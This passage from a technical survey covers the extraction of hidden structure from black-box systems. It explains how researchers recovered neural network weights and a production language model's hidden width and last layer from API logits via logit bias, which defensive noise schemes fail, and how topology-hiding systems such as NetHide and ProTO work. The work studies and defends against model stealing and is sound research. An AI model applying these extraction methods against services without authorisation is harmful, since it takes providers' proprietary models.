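Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the approach to deeper networks in 2020, but they had no efficient general way to find the missing bit, each neuron's sign. A layer of 256 neurons could require trying up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. The test nudges the input in a direction that affects the target neuron strongly and its neighbours weakly. This usually changes the output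 more when the neuron is on, because a neuron that is off blocks the change. Repeating the test at about 200 points was enough to determine a neuron's sign in most layers.

They tested it on a network that classifies small photographs and has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Using two other methods for the first and last hidden layers, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* that the experiment assumed perfect recovery of the earlier layers at each stage, so it was not a complete extraction.

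In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) used the tools of functional extraction for structural extraction. They trained copies on the target's answers, as in distillation, but continued until the weights themselves matched, which ordinary training rarely achieves. Their method relies on most real networks starting from standard random weights, and it chooses queries on which several candidate copies disagree.

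Chen and colleagues' own attack targets PReLU networks, in which a neuron scales down negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. This defeats one earlier method of finding signs and weakens another. But the neuron's output is always steeper on its positive side, so comparing the slopes on the two sides reveals both the neuron's sign and how much it scales down negative inputs.

The table lists attacks that recovered a full set of weights, in some cases with small errors. All of them assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

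| Attack | Hidden layers | Weights and other parameters | What the interface returned | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 12,500 | Logits | 150,000 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | Logits | 1.2 million |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | 1 | 1.6 million | All outputs | 5.5 million |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | 5 | 116,000 | All outputs | 3.3 million |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 47,221 | Raw output | 4.5 million |
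| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 4,421 | Raw output | 670,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 7,970 | Two highest probabilities | 2.5 million |

The largest of these is still tiny compared with commercial models, and size isn't the only obstacle. When Chen and colleagues attacked networks with two hidden layers that took full 784-pixel images as input, the attack often failed to recover some neurons precisely enough to continue. They saw the same problem in large ReLU networks. They also found that attacks based on slope changes don't work when a layer is much wider than the one before it, which fits the first condition in the theorem for deep networks. Goldfeder and colleagues had the most difficulty with networks that narrow and then widen again.

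Returning probabilities instead of logits doesn't help the owner much, because it hides only a constant added to every logit. Returning only the top few probabilities can make some switching points impossible to find. In one of Chen and colleagues' small networks, the attack succeeded with three probabilities per answer and failed with two.

Labels reveal the least about a network. Doubling every logit changes no label, so someone who sees only labels can't determine the overall scale of the outputs. Recovering the rest may still be possible, and Chen and colleagues cite two papers on extracting weights from labels alone, from the cryptography conferences Asiacrypt 2024 and Eurocrypt 2025.

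### Networks that need exponentially many queries

In tomography, an operator with enough independent paths only has to solve a set of linear equations. A neural network, by contrast, can be practically impossible to recover even when it is identifiable in principle.

Jagielski and colleagues prove this by constructing networks that output zero for almost every input. If each input can take p values, a network with one hidden layer of 3k neurons can confine its nonzero outputs to a fraction 1/pᵏ of the possible inputs, so an outsider may need about pᵏ queries to find a nonzero output. For 8-bit images, where p is 256, a network with thirty hidden neurons can require about 10²⁴ queries. They also show that checking whether two networks always agree is NP-hard even for someone who has both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case.

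These are worst cases, and the networks that researchers have attacked were not built to be difficult. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found some neurons in trained networks that were almost never active, but a copy that lacks one of them behaves almost identically. They also mention Blum and Rivest's older result that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. An outsider who can choose the queries is unlikely to face that difficulty.

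### The hidden width of a language model

None of these methods carries over directly to a large language model. Its inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), so an outsider can't change them by small amounts. It also has components, such as attention, that the methods can't handle. But the last step of a language model is simple enough to analyse with linear algebra.

Before choosing the next token, the model computes a hidden vector of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand.

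Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden width is 2. Let the first two logits equal the two hidden numbers, and let the third logit be their sum. Three prompts might then give the logits (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, 2, 7). However many prompts an outsider tries, the third logit is always the sum of the other two, so the matrix of logits never has rank above 2.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove that the rank of any collection of logit vectors is at most h, and that it equals h if W and the collected hidden vectors both have rank h. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so the researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the logit vectors extend in each independent direction. For five of six open models, this gave a width within one of the published value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small,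 they found 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden vectors occupy only about 757 dimensions.

The method also works with probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the average of these logarithms, which gives the logits up to a common constant. The resulting vectors still lie in a space of at most h dimensions.

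At the time, commercial services didn't return full lists of logits or probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Both teams showed that the two features together were enough to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

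| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have made the width look larger. From this they inferred that the model used around 7 billion parameters at a time. This inference is much weaker than the width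 measurement because it assumes the model had the usual proportions.

W, the last layer, can be recovered only up to a symmetry, because the opposite change to W undoes any invertible mixing of the h hidden numbers. This ambiguity is much larger than one scale per neuron, because no ReLU sits between the hidden vector and the logits to restrict the mixing. Many models fix the length of the hidden vector before the last layer, which narrows the ambiguity to a rotation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* recovers W almost exactly, up to a rotation, on a simulated model of width 64.

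### How the providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The paper describes the changes only as similar to the defences it proposes, which prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One proposed defence is to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. The most efficient attack the researchers found without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when both features were available.

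Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this extra cost. They considered it weak protection, because once an outsider finds the space that the outputs occupy and publishes it, everyone else can reconstruct full outputs much more cheaply. Removing logit bias altogether would work better, since they knew of no method that succeeds without it, but customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and control the form of the output. Carlini and colleagues were less sure that removing it would be enough, because other settings might also leak logits.

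Another of their proposals is for the owner to falsify the width by appending extra columns to W and random numbers to the hidden vector, small enough to have little effect on the predictions. In a test on GPT-2 Small, this made the width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might prefer not to fix the leak. Each model has a different space of possible outputs, so customers can use it to check which model they are paying for or to detect an unannounced update. They also argued that knowing a model's width does not help a competitor build a better one.

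### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* argues that the obstacle is identifiability, and that a better algorithm wouldn't remove it. The evidence comes from small simulated models, so it doesn't prove that the same is true of commercial models.

In one simulation, the layer below the last has 64 inputs and 32 neurons, but the data reaching it varies in only 8 dimensions. The components of its weights along the other 56 dimensions don't affect the output, so an outsider can't determine 1,792 of the weights' 2,048 degrees of freedom, whatever prompts they send. Adding two neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights also leaves every output unchanged, so an outsider can't tell whether the layer has 32 neurons, 34 or more. Stock and Gribonval's theorem shows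 that a network's outputs determine the width of a hidden layer, but it assumes that there are no twins, which excludes such pairs.

The same simulation shows that the rank of the outputs can be a misleading estimate of hidden width. The model's hidden width is 64, but its logits have a rank of only 40, and nothing in the singular values indicates that 40 is wrong. Within small neighbourhoods, the outputs vary in only seven or eight directions. An outsider could detect from this that the model passes its data through a bottleneck of about eight dimensions, without learning the weights that create it.

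## How much perturbation leaves several structures possible

An outsider who sees exact outputs can often rule out every hidden structure but one, up to symmetries. An owner perturbs the outputs so that more structures fit them. Whether this works depends as much on what the outsider knows about the perturbation as on its size.

### The consistent set

Write s for a hidden structure and g(s) for the exact outputs it would produce. The owner releases z = M(g(s), k), where M is the perturbation rule and k is any secret it uses, such as a key or a random draw. The consistent set is

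C(z) = { s : M(g(s), k) = z for some k that the outsider can't rule out }

If the outsider knows M, and M is reversible and uses no secret, the perturbation hides nothing. For example, if the owner adds 1 ms to every shared-path delay, an outsider who knows this can subtract it to turn 6, 3 and 3 back into 5, 2 and 2. If the outsider is wrong about M, the set may not contain the true structure.

A secret helps only if different values of the secret lead to different structures. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested ways to hide a language model's width, which an outsider can read from the rank of its logits. If the owner adds the same secret list of numbers to the logits of every answer, the outsider can subtract one answer's logits from those of all the others, which cancels the list, and then compute the rank as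 before.

Two of their other attempts failed in more surprising ways. Multiplying all the logits in an answer by a random factor between 1 and 11 made the model's output much worse, but the width stayed visible because rescaling a matrix's rows doesn't change its rank. They also sorted random noise into the same order as the logits before adding it, so that the most likely token would stay the most likely. The sorted noise revealed the width even without the logits, because its order came from the model's hidden vector.

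With some kinds of random noise, any structure could in principle have produced any output, so the consistent set contains every structure. The examples below therefore rule out structures that would require a very improbable error, defined here as one of more than three standard deviations.

### Half the length of a link

In the three-receiver network, the exact shared-path delays are x₁₂ = 5, x₁₃ = 2 and x₂₃ = 2 ms, and the internal link takes 3 ms. Suppose the outsider knows that any internal link takes at least 3 ms and that the owner may have changed each reading by up to 1.5 ms. If all three readings come out as 3.5, each of the three branching trees explains them equally well:

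| Receivers paired in the tree | Exact readings (ms) | Changes that give 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | Additions that give 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5, 2, 2 | −1.5, +1.5, +1.5 | 0, +3, +3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 5, 2 | +1.5, −1.5, +1.5 | +3, 0, +3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 2, 5 | +1.5, +1.5, −1.5 | +3, +3, 0 |

Smaller changes would not hide the structure. In the tree that pairs receivers 1 and 2, x₁₂ is at least 3 ms larger than x₁₃, and in the tree that pairs receivers 1 and 3, x₁₂ is at least 3 ms smaller. If each reading moves by less than 1.5 ms, which is half the length of the internal link, the larger reading stays larger and the outsider still finds the right pair.

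The last column is for the case where the owner can raise readings but not lower them. The lowest set of readings that all three trees can reach is then 5, 5, 5, which requires a perturbation of the full 3 ms.

Adding delay to packets can also lower a shared-path reading. An outsider who can time packets between receivers calculates x₁₂ as (9 + 8 − 7)/2 = 5, where 7 ms is the delay between receivers 1 and 2. If the owner delays those packets by 3 ms, the result falls to (9 + 8 − 10)/2 = 3.5. Delaying packets from the source to receiver 3 by 3 ms raises the other two readings to 3.5. The owner can therefore produce the ambiguous readings by only adding delay, but the affected packets arrive 3 ms late.

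The same threshold applies to much larger trees. Atteson (1999) proved it for the distances between a tree's endpoints in *The Performance of Neighbor-Joining Methods of Phylogenetic Reconstruction*. For trees that only split two ways, neighbour-joining returns the right tree whenever every distance is off by less than half the length of the shortest internal link, and no method can guarantee success with larger errors (Gascuel and Steel, 2014, *A ‘stochastic safety radius’ for distance-based tree reconstruction*).

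*Efficient and Dynamic Routing Topology Inference From End-to-End Measurements* (Ni, Xie and colleagues, 2010) applies additive distances of this kind to routing trees, and Ni and Tatikonda prove that rooted neighbour-joining reaches the half-link limit. Their proof compares two shared-path delays at a time, such as x₁₂ and x₁₃. The difference between them depends on four distances, each multiplied by one half. If every distance is off by less than half a link, the difference changes by less than one link, which is too little to reverse their order.

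Most routing trees have some routers that split traffic three or more ways, which makes the owner's task easier because the outsider must also decide whether a small difference between readings is a real link or an error. Readings of 4.25, 2.75 and 2.75 fit the true tree with errors of 0.75 ms, a quarter of the link, and fit a single three-way fork at 3.5 ms equally well. Ni and Tatikonda prove that their method tolerates errors up to a quarter of the shortest link and conjecture that no method can do better. A version of this example with a longer first link confirms the conjecture, since a method guaranteed to tolerate larger errors would have to return two different trees for the same distances.

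### Random errors of the same size

The half-link threshold describes the worst case, in which all the errors push the outsider towards the wrong tree. Random errors rarely line up like that. Gascuel and Steel work through the case of four endpoints, which here are the source and the three receivers. Suppose each of the six distances between them has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 ms, half the internal link. The chance that all six errors stay below the threshold is only about 10%, but the outsider still finds the right tree at least 95% of the time. (The paper says 98%, but its formula gives 95%.)

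An owner who adds random errors of about the threshold size therefore gains very little, even if the outsider measures each distance only once. If the owner instead chooses the errors to fit the tree, as in the table above, the outsider has a one-in-three chance of guessing the structure correctly.

Random errors do more damage in larger trees because they have more places to mislead the outsider. Gascuel and Steel show that the tolerable standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), where N is the number of endpoints. If their results for very large trees already hold at 1,000 endpoints, then in a network whose shortest internal link takes 3 ms, the outsider can tolerate random errors with a standard deviation of up to somewhere between 0.8 and 1.1 ms. Above that limit, no method is reliable on every tree.

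### Averaging away independent noise

An outsider doesn't have to settle for one measurement. If each probe gets fresh noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average of n probes has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ = 10 ms, the outsider needs three standard errors to fit within the 1.5 ms threshold:

3 × 10/√n = 1.5, so n = 400

Doubling the noise to 20 ms raises the number of probes from 400 to 1,600. Hou and colleagues report that outsiders already measure each pair of receivers hundreds or thousands of times to remove ordinary network noise, usually with tens of milliseconds between probes. At one probe every 30 ms, 400 probes for each of the three pairs would take 36 seconds. For measurements of packet loss, Ni and Tatikonda prove that the chance of reconstructing the wrong tree falls exponentially with the number of probes.

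Noise that can only add delay doesn't average to zero. But if its average is the same for every reading, averaging still gives the outsider the right tree, with a constant error in the first stretch, as when the owner added 1 ms to everything. The outsider can sometimes avoid that error too by taking the smallest reading instead of the average. If each reading has a 50% chance of no added delay, the smallest of ten is exact with a probability of 99.9%, ignoring delays from other traffic.

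### Noise that stays the same when the query repeats

The obvious remedy is to fix the noise for each query, so that repeating the query returns the same answer. A network owner can give each pair of receivers its own fixed error. A model owner can generate the noise from the input with a keyed pseudorandom function, whose output is always the same for the same input but looks random to anyone without the key.

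Repeating a query is then useless, but an outsider can send similar queries instead. Suppose a model returns a score for a photograph, and the outsider sends 100 copies, each with barely visible changes to a few pixels. The true scores are almost equal and the 100 errors are unrelated, so averaging the answers makes the error about ten times smaller. This works as long as the model is smooth, meaning that small changes to the input change the true output only slightly.

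Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, calculate how much smoothness helps. In their setting, the outsider sends n random inputs, each of which gets independent noise of variance U, and estimates the output at any point by averaging the answers to the nearest inputs. If the output can't change faster than in proportion to the input, the squared error of the copy shrinks like

(U/n)^(2/(d + 2))

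where d is the number of input dimensions. With one dimension, 1,000 times as many queries make the squared error 100 times smaller. With ten dimensions, the same increase makes it only about three times smaller, because near neighbours are much rarer. An outsider who knows the form of the model, for example that it is a polynomial of a certain degree, typically gets an error proportional to U/n in place of this slower rate.

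A network's tree shape has a similar effect. If ten receivers split at the first router into two groups of five, all 25 pairs with one receiver in each group have the same true shared-path delay. Even if each pair has its own fixed error, averaging the 25 readings makes the error five times smaller. Rooted neighbour-joining does some of this automatically, since it averages two receivers' readings whenever it joins them.

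Errors on similar queries must be correlated, or the outsider can average them out. Wang and colleagues examine noise whose correlation between two answers k places apart falls slowly, like k^(−γ). If γ is 0.2, the part of the squared error that comes from this correlation is still a quarter of its original size after 1,000 queries. The owner gets the most protection by arranging the noise in order of the inputs, which requires seeing all the queries before answering any. If the outsider demands each answer immediately, the owner can only arrange the noise in order of arrival, and the outsider may learn the function faster.

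At the extreme, the errors are perfectly correlated, so every answer has the same error. Wang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no other perturbation of the same size protects better against nearest-neighbour averaging, because averaging cannot remove an error that every answer shares. But they measure protection by the error in the copy's outputs. A constant error does not hide structure, because it leaves a network's branching and a neural network's slopes unchanged.

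### How much noise hides a model's width

To find a model's hidden width, an outsider needs to count the independent directions in which its outputs vary, but doesn't need an accurate value for any single output. Suppose the model's V exact outputs vary in only h directions, and the owner adds fresh, independent noise of variance τ² to each output. Let λ be the variance of the exact outputs along the weakest of those h directions.

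With a limited number of queries, noise alone makes some directions look stronger than others. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) gives the threshold for a real signal to stand out. For noise of variance 1 and n samples of V variables, the largest estimated variance separates from the rest only if the true variance in some direction is greater than 1 + √(V/n).

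Dividing the noisy outputs by τ gives noise of variance 1, and the variance along the weakest direction becomes 1 + λ/τ². It stands out when λ/τ² is greater than √(V/n), which means that the number of queries must exceed

n = Vτ⁴/λ²

With V = 100, τ = 1 and λ = 0.25, this is 1,600 queries. The noise alone then produces estimated variances of up to 1.56, and so does the weakest direction, whose true variance is 1.25. With 6,400 queries, the noise reaches 1.27 and the weakest direction gives 1.33, so the outsider can distinguish it from the noise.

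The formula contains τ⁴, so doubling τ to 2 multiplies the required queries by 16, from 1,600 to 25,600. The same doubling would require only four times as many probes to average a known path's delay. The requirement grows faster here because the outsider doesn't know which direction to look in.

The outsider can undo most of the effect of the doubled noise by repeating prompts. Averaging the answers to 16 repetitions of each prompt reduces the noise variance from 4 to 0.25, and the formula then requires only 100 different prompts. The total is 1,600 queries, the same as before the owner doubled the noise.

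The formula is only a rough guide for a real language model. Baik and colleagues prove their threshold for complex-valued Gaussian data, with at least as many samples as variables, and only conjecture it for real-valued data. They also assume that the number of signal directions stays fixed while V and n grow, whereas a language model has thousands of such directions. Their theorem concerns the largest variance, so applying it to the weakest direction goes beyond what they proved.

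### Testing the noise on a language model

Boyle and colleagues tested noise on Mistral-7B, an open model with a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They collected logits for 10,000 prompts of two random tokens each, and added a fixed amount to a random half of the logits for each prompt. With 0.1 added, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. With 0.5, the singular value curve only bent, and with 1 or 2 it showed no sign of the width.

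Averaging removed the protection that fresh noise gave. At a noise level of 2, the model's width seemed to become visible again after the researchers averaged about 40 noisy versions of the same set of answers.

The proposed defence generates the noise from the model's last hidden vector and a secret key. It doesn't use the last few tokens of the prompt, which an earlier watermarking method used, because an outsider could end every prompt with the same tokens. Every answer would then get the same noise, and the outsider could subtract it.

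This defence withstood averaging over 50 sets of answers, but averaging was not the strongest attack. Repeating a prompt returns the same noise, so each set used new prompts. Averaging answers to unrelated prompts weakens the signal as much as the noise, which leaves λ/τ² unchanged. An outsider would do better to keep all 500,000 answers separate because, according to the formula, 50 times as many queries would reveal directions about seven times weaker. The researchers leave open whether the defence eventually fails.

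The noise also degrades the model's outputs. The table compares three perturbations that defeated every attack the researchers tried. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the last column shows how much of the probability moved from one token to another.

| Perturbation of the logits | MMLU score | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of them | 55.3% | 14% |
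| 2 added to half of them | 49.3% | 34% |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter of them | 56.6% | 50% |

Softplus is the function log(1 + eˣ), which makes every number positive and keeps their order. It hides nothing by itself, because an outsider can reverse it even when the owner first multiplies each answer's logits by a random factor. Adding a constant to some of the results wasn't enough either, since one attack still estimated the width at 3,600. The researchers found no attack that worked against Gaussian noise.

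The least harmful perturbation differs between the two right-hand columns. The softplus method is the best of the three for a customer who only wants the most likely next word, and the worst for one who needs accurate probabilities.

### A limit on the outsider's chance of success

Noisy readings can reveal something about a network without determining its layout. Du and colleagues use the amount of information that leaks, measured in bits, to set an upper limit on the outsider's chance of success. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

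Suppose that K trees are equally likely at first. Identifying one takes log₂K bits, and if the readings leak I bits, log₂K − I remain. The outsider now guesses, and is right with probability p. Finding out whether the guess was right is worth at most one bit. If it was wrong, which has probability 1 − p, naming the true tree takes at most another log₂K bits. Together these must cover the remaining uncertainty:

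log₂K − I ≤ 1 + (1 − p) log₂K

Rearranging gives

p ≤ (I + 1)/log₂K

This is a form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With ten receivers, there are 34,459,425 possible trees with only two-way splits, so log₂K is about 25. If the readings leak 5 bits about the tree, the outsider's chance of finding the exact tree is at most (5 + 1)/25, or 24%.

The bound can be far above the outsider's true chance of success. If the 5 bits always narrow the choice to one thirty-second of the trees, about a million remain and a guess will almost certainly be wrong. But if the perturbation reveals the whole tree one time in five and nothing otherwise, the average leak is also 5 bits and the outsider succeeds 20% of the time. Even with no leak, the bound allows a 4% chance, although a blind guess would succeed once in 34 million tries. The bound also covers only exact recovery of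 the tree, while an attacker who wants to flood one link may need only part of it.

The bound assumes that every tree is equally likely beforehand. An outsider who knows how engineers usually build networks can discard many of them. If that knowledge reduces the uncertainty from 25 bits to 10, the same argument allows a success rate of up to 84% with a leak of 5 bits.

A more serious problem is that Du and colleagues don't calculate I for their defence. They consider it too hard to minimise directly, so they maximise the expected difference between the outsider's tree and the true one. To connect the two, they assume that the outsider's belief in each tree falls exponentially with its distance from the true tree. The readings don't appear in this formula, so changing them could not change the belief. The formula also centres the belief on the true tree, which is what the outsider is trying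 to find.

Their simulated attacker uses a different formula, which scores each tree by how well it reproduces the readings. The resulting belief does depend on the data, but the formula assumes that the attacker knows the link delays and doesn't account for the defence.

Without the assumed belief, a large error doesn't mean that little information leaked. Suppose an owner secretly lists all the trees in pairs and always releases the readings for the true tree's partner. An outsider who trusts the readings will always infer the wrong tree, but the readings still contain all 25 bits, so anyone who obtains the list can recover the true tree.

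### Impossible, costlier or wrong

A perturbation can achieve three different things, and the size of the outsider's error in a single test doesn't reveal which.

An outsider can't recover the structure if different structures lead to the same released outputs, however many queries they send. If the owner releases 5, 5, 5 for all three branching trees, even someone who knows the rule can't tell them apart. That person could identify the tree if only one of the three led to 5, 5, 5. The owner therefore has to decide what to release for networks other than the real one, and a test on a single network can't check those decisions.

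Noise drawn afresh for each query can be averaged out, so it only increases the number of queries needed to recover the structure. That can still be useful if the owner limits or monitors queries. Hou and colleagues detect probes partly by looking for the long bursts of similar packets that averaging requires.

Third, the outsider may recover the wrong structure and believe it. If the owner of the three-receiver network releases readings of 2, 5 and 2, an outsider who trusts them pairs receivers 1 and 3 and has no reason to keep probing. Hou and colleagues aim for this kind of deception. Their fake tree is independent of the real one, so someone who discovers the deception still learns nothing about the real tree, a protection that the pairing scheme with the secret list lacks.

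Wang and colleagues describe a way to mislead someone copying a model. It applies when the model is a polynomial and the copyist chooses its degree using a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity. The owner adds small, calculated errors to the answers so that the copyist chooses too high a degree, and the resulting copy can be much less accurate than the answers it was fitted to. But the owner has to see the whole batch of queries first and know how the copyist will analyse the answers.

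## Systems that hide network topology, and how well they work

Researchers have built several systems that show outsiders a false map of a network while its traffic still uses the real links. Some change the replies to traceroute. Others delay packets so that outsiders who measure from the edge infer the wrong tree.

### False replies to traceroute

Every internet packet carries a counter, called its time to live, which each router lowers by one. The router that lowers it to zero discards the packet and notifies the sender. Traceroute sends packets with counters starting at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses these notifications to list the addresses of the routers along a path in order.

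NetHide, built by Meier and colleagues, protects against link flooding by showing a false map of the network, in which no link would overload even if the attacker used every route at once. Among the maps that meet this requirement, NetHide looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of accuracy and utility scores.

Accuracy measures how similar the reported route is to the real one. If packets pass routers A, C, D and E but traceroute reports A, D and E, the lists differ by one deletion. Accuracy is one minus the number of changes divided by the combined length of the lists, which here is 1 − 1/(4 + 3), or about 0.86. Utility measures how closely a probe's actual path follows the links in the reported route, which determines whether a broken link shows up in the right place. To keep utility high, NetHide sends each probe through the real network to the router named on the false map, and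 that router answers it. This also makes the reply times more realistic.

There are too many possible maps to compare them all, so NetHide draws 100 random sets of routes towards each router and finds the best combination. On Switch, a network of 42 routers that connects Swiss universities, it reduced the average number of flows per link on the map by more than 80% and left more than 80% of the routes unchanged. Adding links at random to get the same reduction left only about 15% of the routes unchanged. With NetHide, users could still correctly trace more than 90% of link failures.

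In another simulation, 20% of a network's links were open to flooding, and the attacker could send twice as many flows as a perfectly informed attacker would need. NetHide held the attacker's success rate to 1%, with 90% accuracy and 72% utility. An attacker who could send four times as many flows as necessary succeeded even when choosing them at random.

An outsider can't be certain that NetHide's map is false, because NetHide shows a real network unchanged when it already meets the security requirement. The consistent set therefore always contains at least the false map and the real network, but one may be far more likely than the other. Meier and colleagues argue that estimating these likelihoods would take a lot of computation. They leave a formal limit on the attacker's chance of success as an open problem.

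*EqualNet* (Kim, Marin and colleagues, 2022) reports several weaknesses in NetHide and two similar systems. Hiding one busy link doesn't hide which routers appear most often in the traces. The false maps contain only real routers, which keeps them close to the real topology. An outsider can also learn more by comparing maps from different dates.

Their own system lets a router reply under several invented addresses. A router that would have appeared in 400 traces can then look like four routers that appear in 100 each. The invented addresses belong to the same block as the real one, so the operator can still tell roughly where a fault is. In a network of 71 routers, reducing the gap between the most and least visible routers by 20% took about nine invented addresses per router, and reducing it by 80% took about 75.

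Neither system prevents someone from inferring the topology from delays. Both change the replies to packets that expire inside the network, but packets that reach a receiver still take the real route. An outsider timing packets across the three-receiver network would still measure shared-path delays of 5, 2 and 2 ms. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that even traceroute's timings can leak information if some links are much slower than others.

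### Detecting and delaying probes

Hou and colleagues designed ProTO to protect against measurements from the edge. It briefly delays suspected probes as they leave the network, with delays set so that the attacker reconstructs a fake tree. The researchers decided against blocking probes because an attacker would notice and try again, and because layouts rarely change, a single success would be enough. Blocking would also stop any ordinary traffic that the system mistook for probes.

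ProTO first has to recognise the probes. It compares each packet with the most similar packets in a labelled collection, using 36 features such as the packet's path, its size and the time since the previous packet. Probes resemble one another because they come in long bursts. Starting from 2,000 labelled packets, the detector caught 98.5% of probes on the smallest test network and wrongly flagged 4.0% of ordinary packets. After adding newly classified packets to the collection, it caught 99.9% and wrongly flagged 3.0%.

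Most of the packets that ProTO delays may still be ordinary ones. If one packet in 1,000 is a probe, then out of a million packets the detector would flag 999 probes and about 30,000 ordinary packets.

The probes in these tests came from established measurement methods. Hou and colleagues argue that no attacker can avoid the telltale patterns, but they didn't test probes designed to evade the detector. The detector also can't distinguish an authorised user's measurements from an attacker's. SecureNT was designed to deal with that problem.

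### Making the delays fit a fake tree

ProTO generates random tables of zeros and ones until one of them describes a valid tree. This fake matrix has the same dimensions as A, the true matrix of receiver pairs and internal links. ProTO then looks for a matrix F that turns the true matrix into the fake one:

FA = A_fake

The true readings are x = Aμ, where μ lists the link delays. Multiplying them by F gives Fx = FAμ = A_fake μ, the readings the fake tree would produce with the real link delays.

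In the three-receiver network, the links have delays of 2 and 3 ms, and the readings x₁₂, x₁₃ and x₂₃ are 5, 2 and 2. If the fake tree pairs receivers 1 and 3, F only has to swap the first two readings, giving 2, 5 and 2. Many other matrices satisfy the equation, but whichever one ProTO chooses, the readings are the same, A_fake μ.

These readings present a difficulty, because x₁₂ has to fall from 5 to 2. Hou and colleagues assume that the owner can slow packets down but not speed them up, so they require each reading to rise by an amount between zero and a set limit. ProTO therefore looks for the F that brings FA as close as possible to the fake matrix within those bounds. If the limit is at least 3 ms, the calculation for the three-receiver network gives these results:

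| Reading | True value (ms) | Fake tree pairs 1 and 3: wanted | Released | Fake tree pairs 2 and 3: wanted | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁₂ | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| x₁₃ | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Readings of 5, 5 and 2 fit no tree exactly, since the two smaller ones should be equal, so the attacker would have reason to suspect tampering. The true tree and the fake one fit the readings equally well, so the true tree would still be a candidate.

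The paper is inconsistent about this bound. When Hou and colleagues rewrite the problem for a computer to solve, the lower bound on each released reading becomes zero instead of the reading's true value. That would allow readings of 2, 5 and 2. An owner could produce a lower reading in a three-packet probe by holding the first small packet longer than the second, which narrows the gap between them. Alternatively, the owner could change the link delays as well as the tree. Readings of 5, 8 and 5 fit the fake tree exactly without lowering any reading, but one of them has to rise by 6 ms.

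### What ProTO achieved

Hou and colleagues tested ProTO on virtual copies of three real networks, with 15, 42 and 197 nodes. They compared the attacker's tree with the true one using edit distance, the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other. The similarity score is one minus this distance divided by the number of changes needed to delete the first tree and build the second from nothing. For example, two trees of ten nodes each that are eight changes apart score 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

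Without a defence, an attacker who sent 10,000 probes along each path recovered a tree whose similarity to the real one was close to 1. With ProTO, the similarity fell to about 0.6, which is also the average score for a randomly generated tree. The attacker's tree closely resembled the fake tree that ProTO was meant to show.

Wrongly flagged packets took 31–37% longer on average to cross a lightly loaded network and 39–45% longer to cross a busier one. Over all ordinary packets, the total delay rose by about 1.3% and 2.0%. (Delaying 3% of packets by 31–45% would add only 0.9–1.4% if they were typical packets. The flagged ones were probably slower than average to begin with, or there were more of them.)

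### The gap in ProTO's secrecy proof

Hou and colleagues also offer a proof that the attacker learns nothing about the real network. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let B be the true matrix as the attacker sees it, an unknown with some probability for each possible tree. ProTO draws the fake matrix independently of the true one, so learning it leaves the uncertainty unchanged:

H(B | A_fake) = H(B)

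The equation is correct for any independent draw, but the attacker receives the delayed readings Fx, not the fake matrix. ProTO calculates F from the true matrix.

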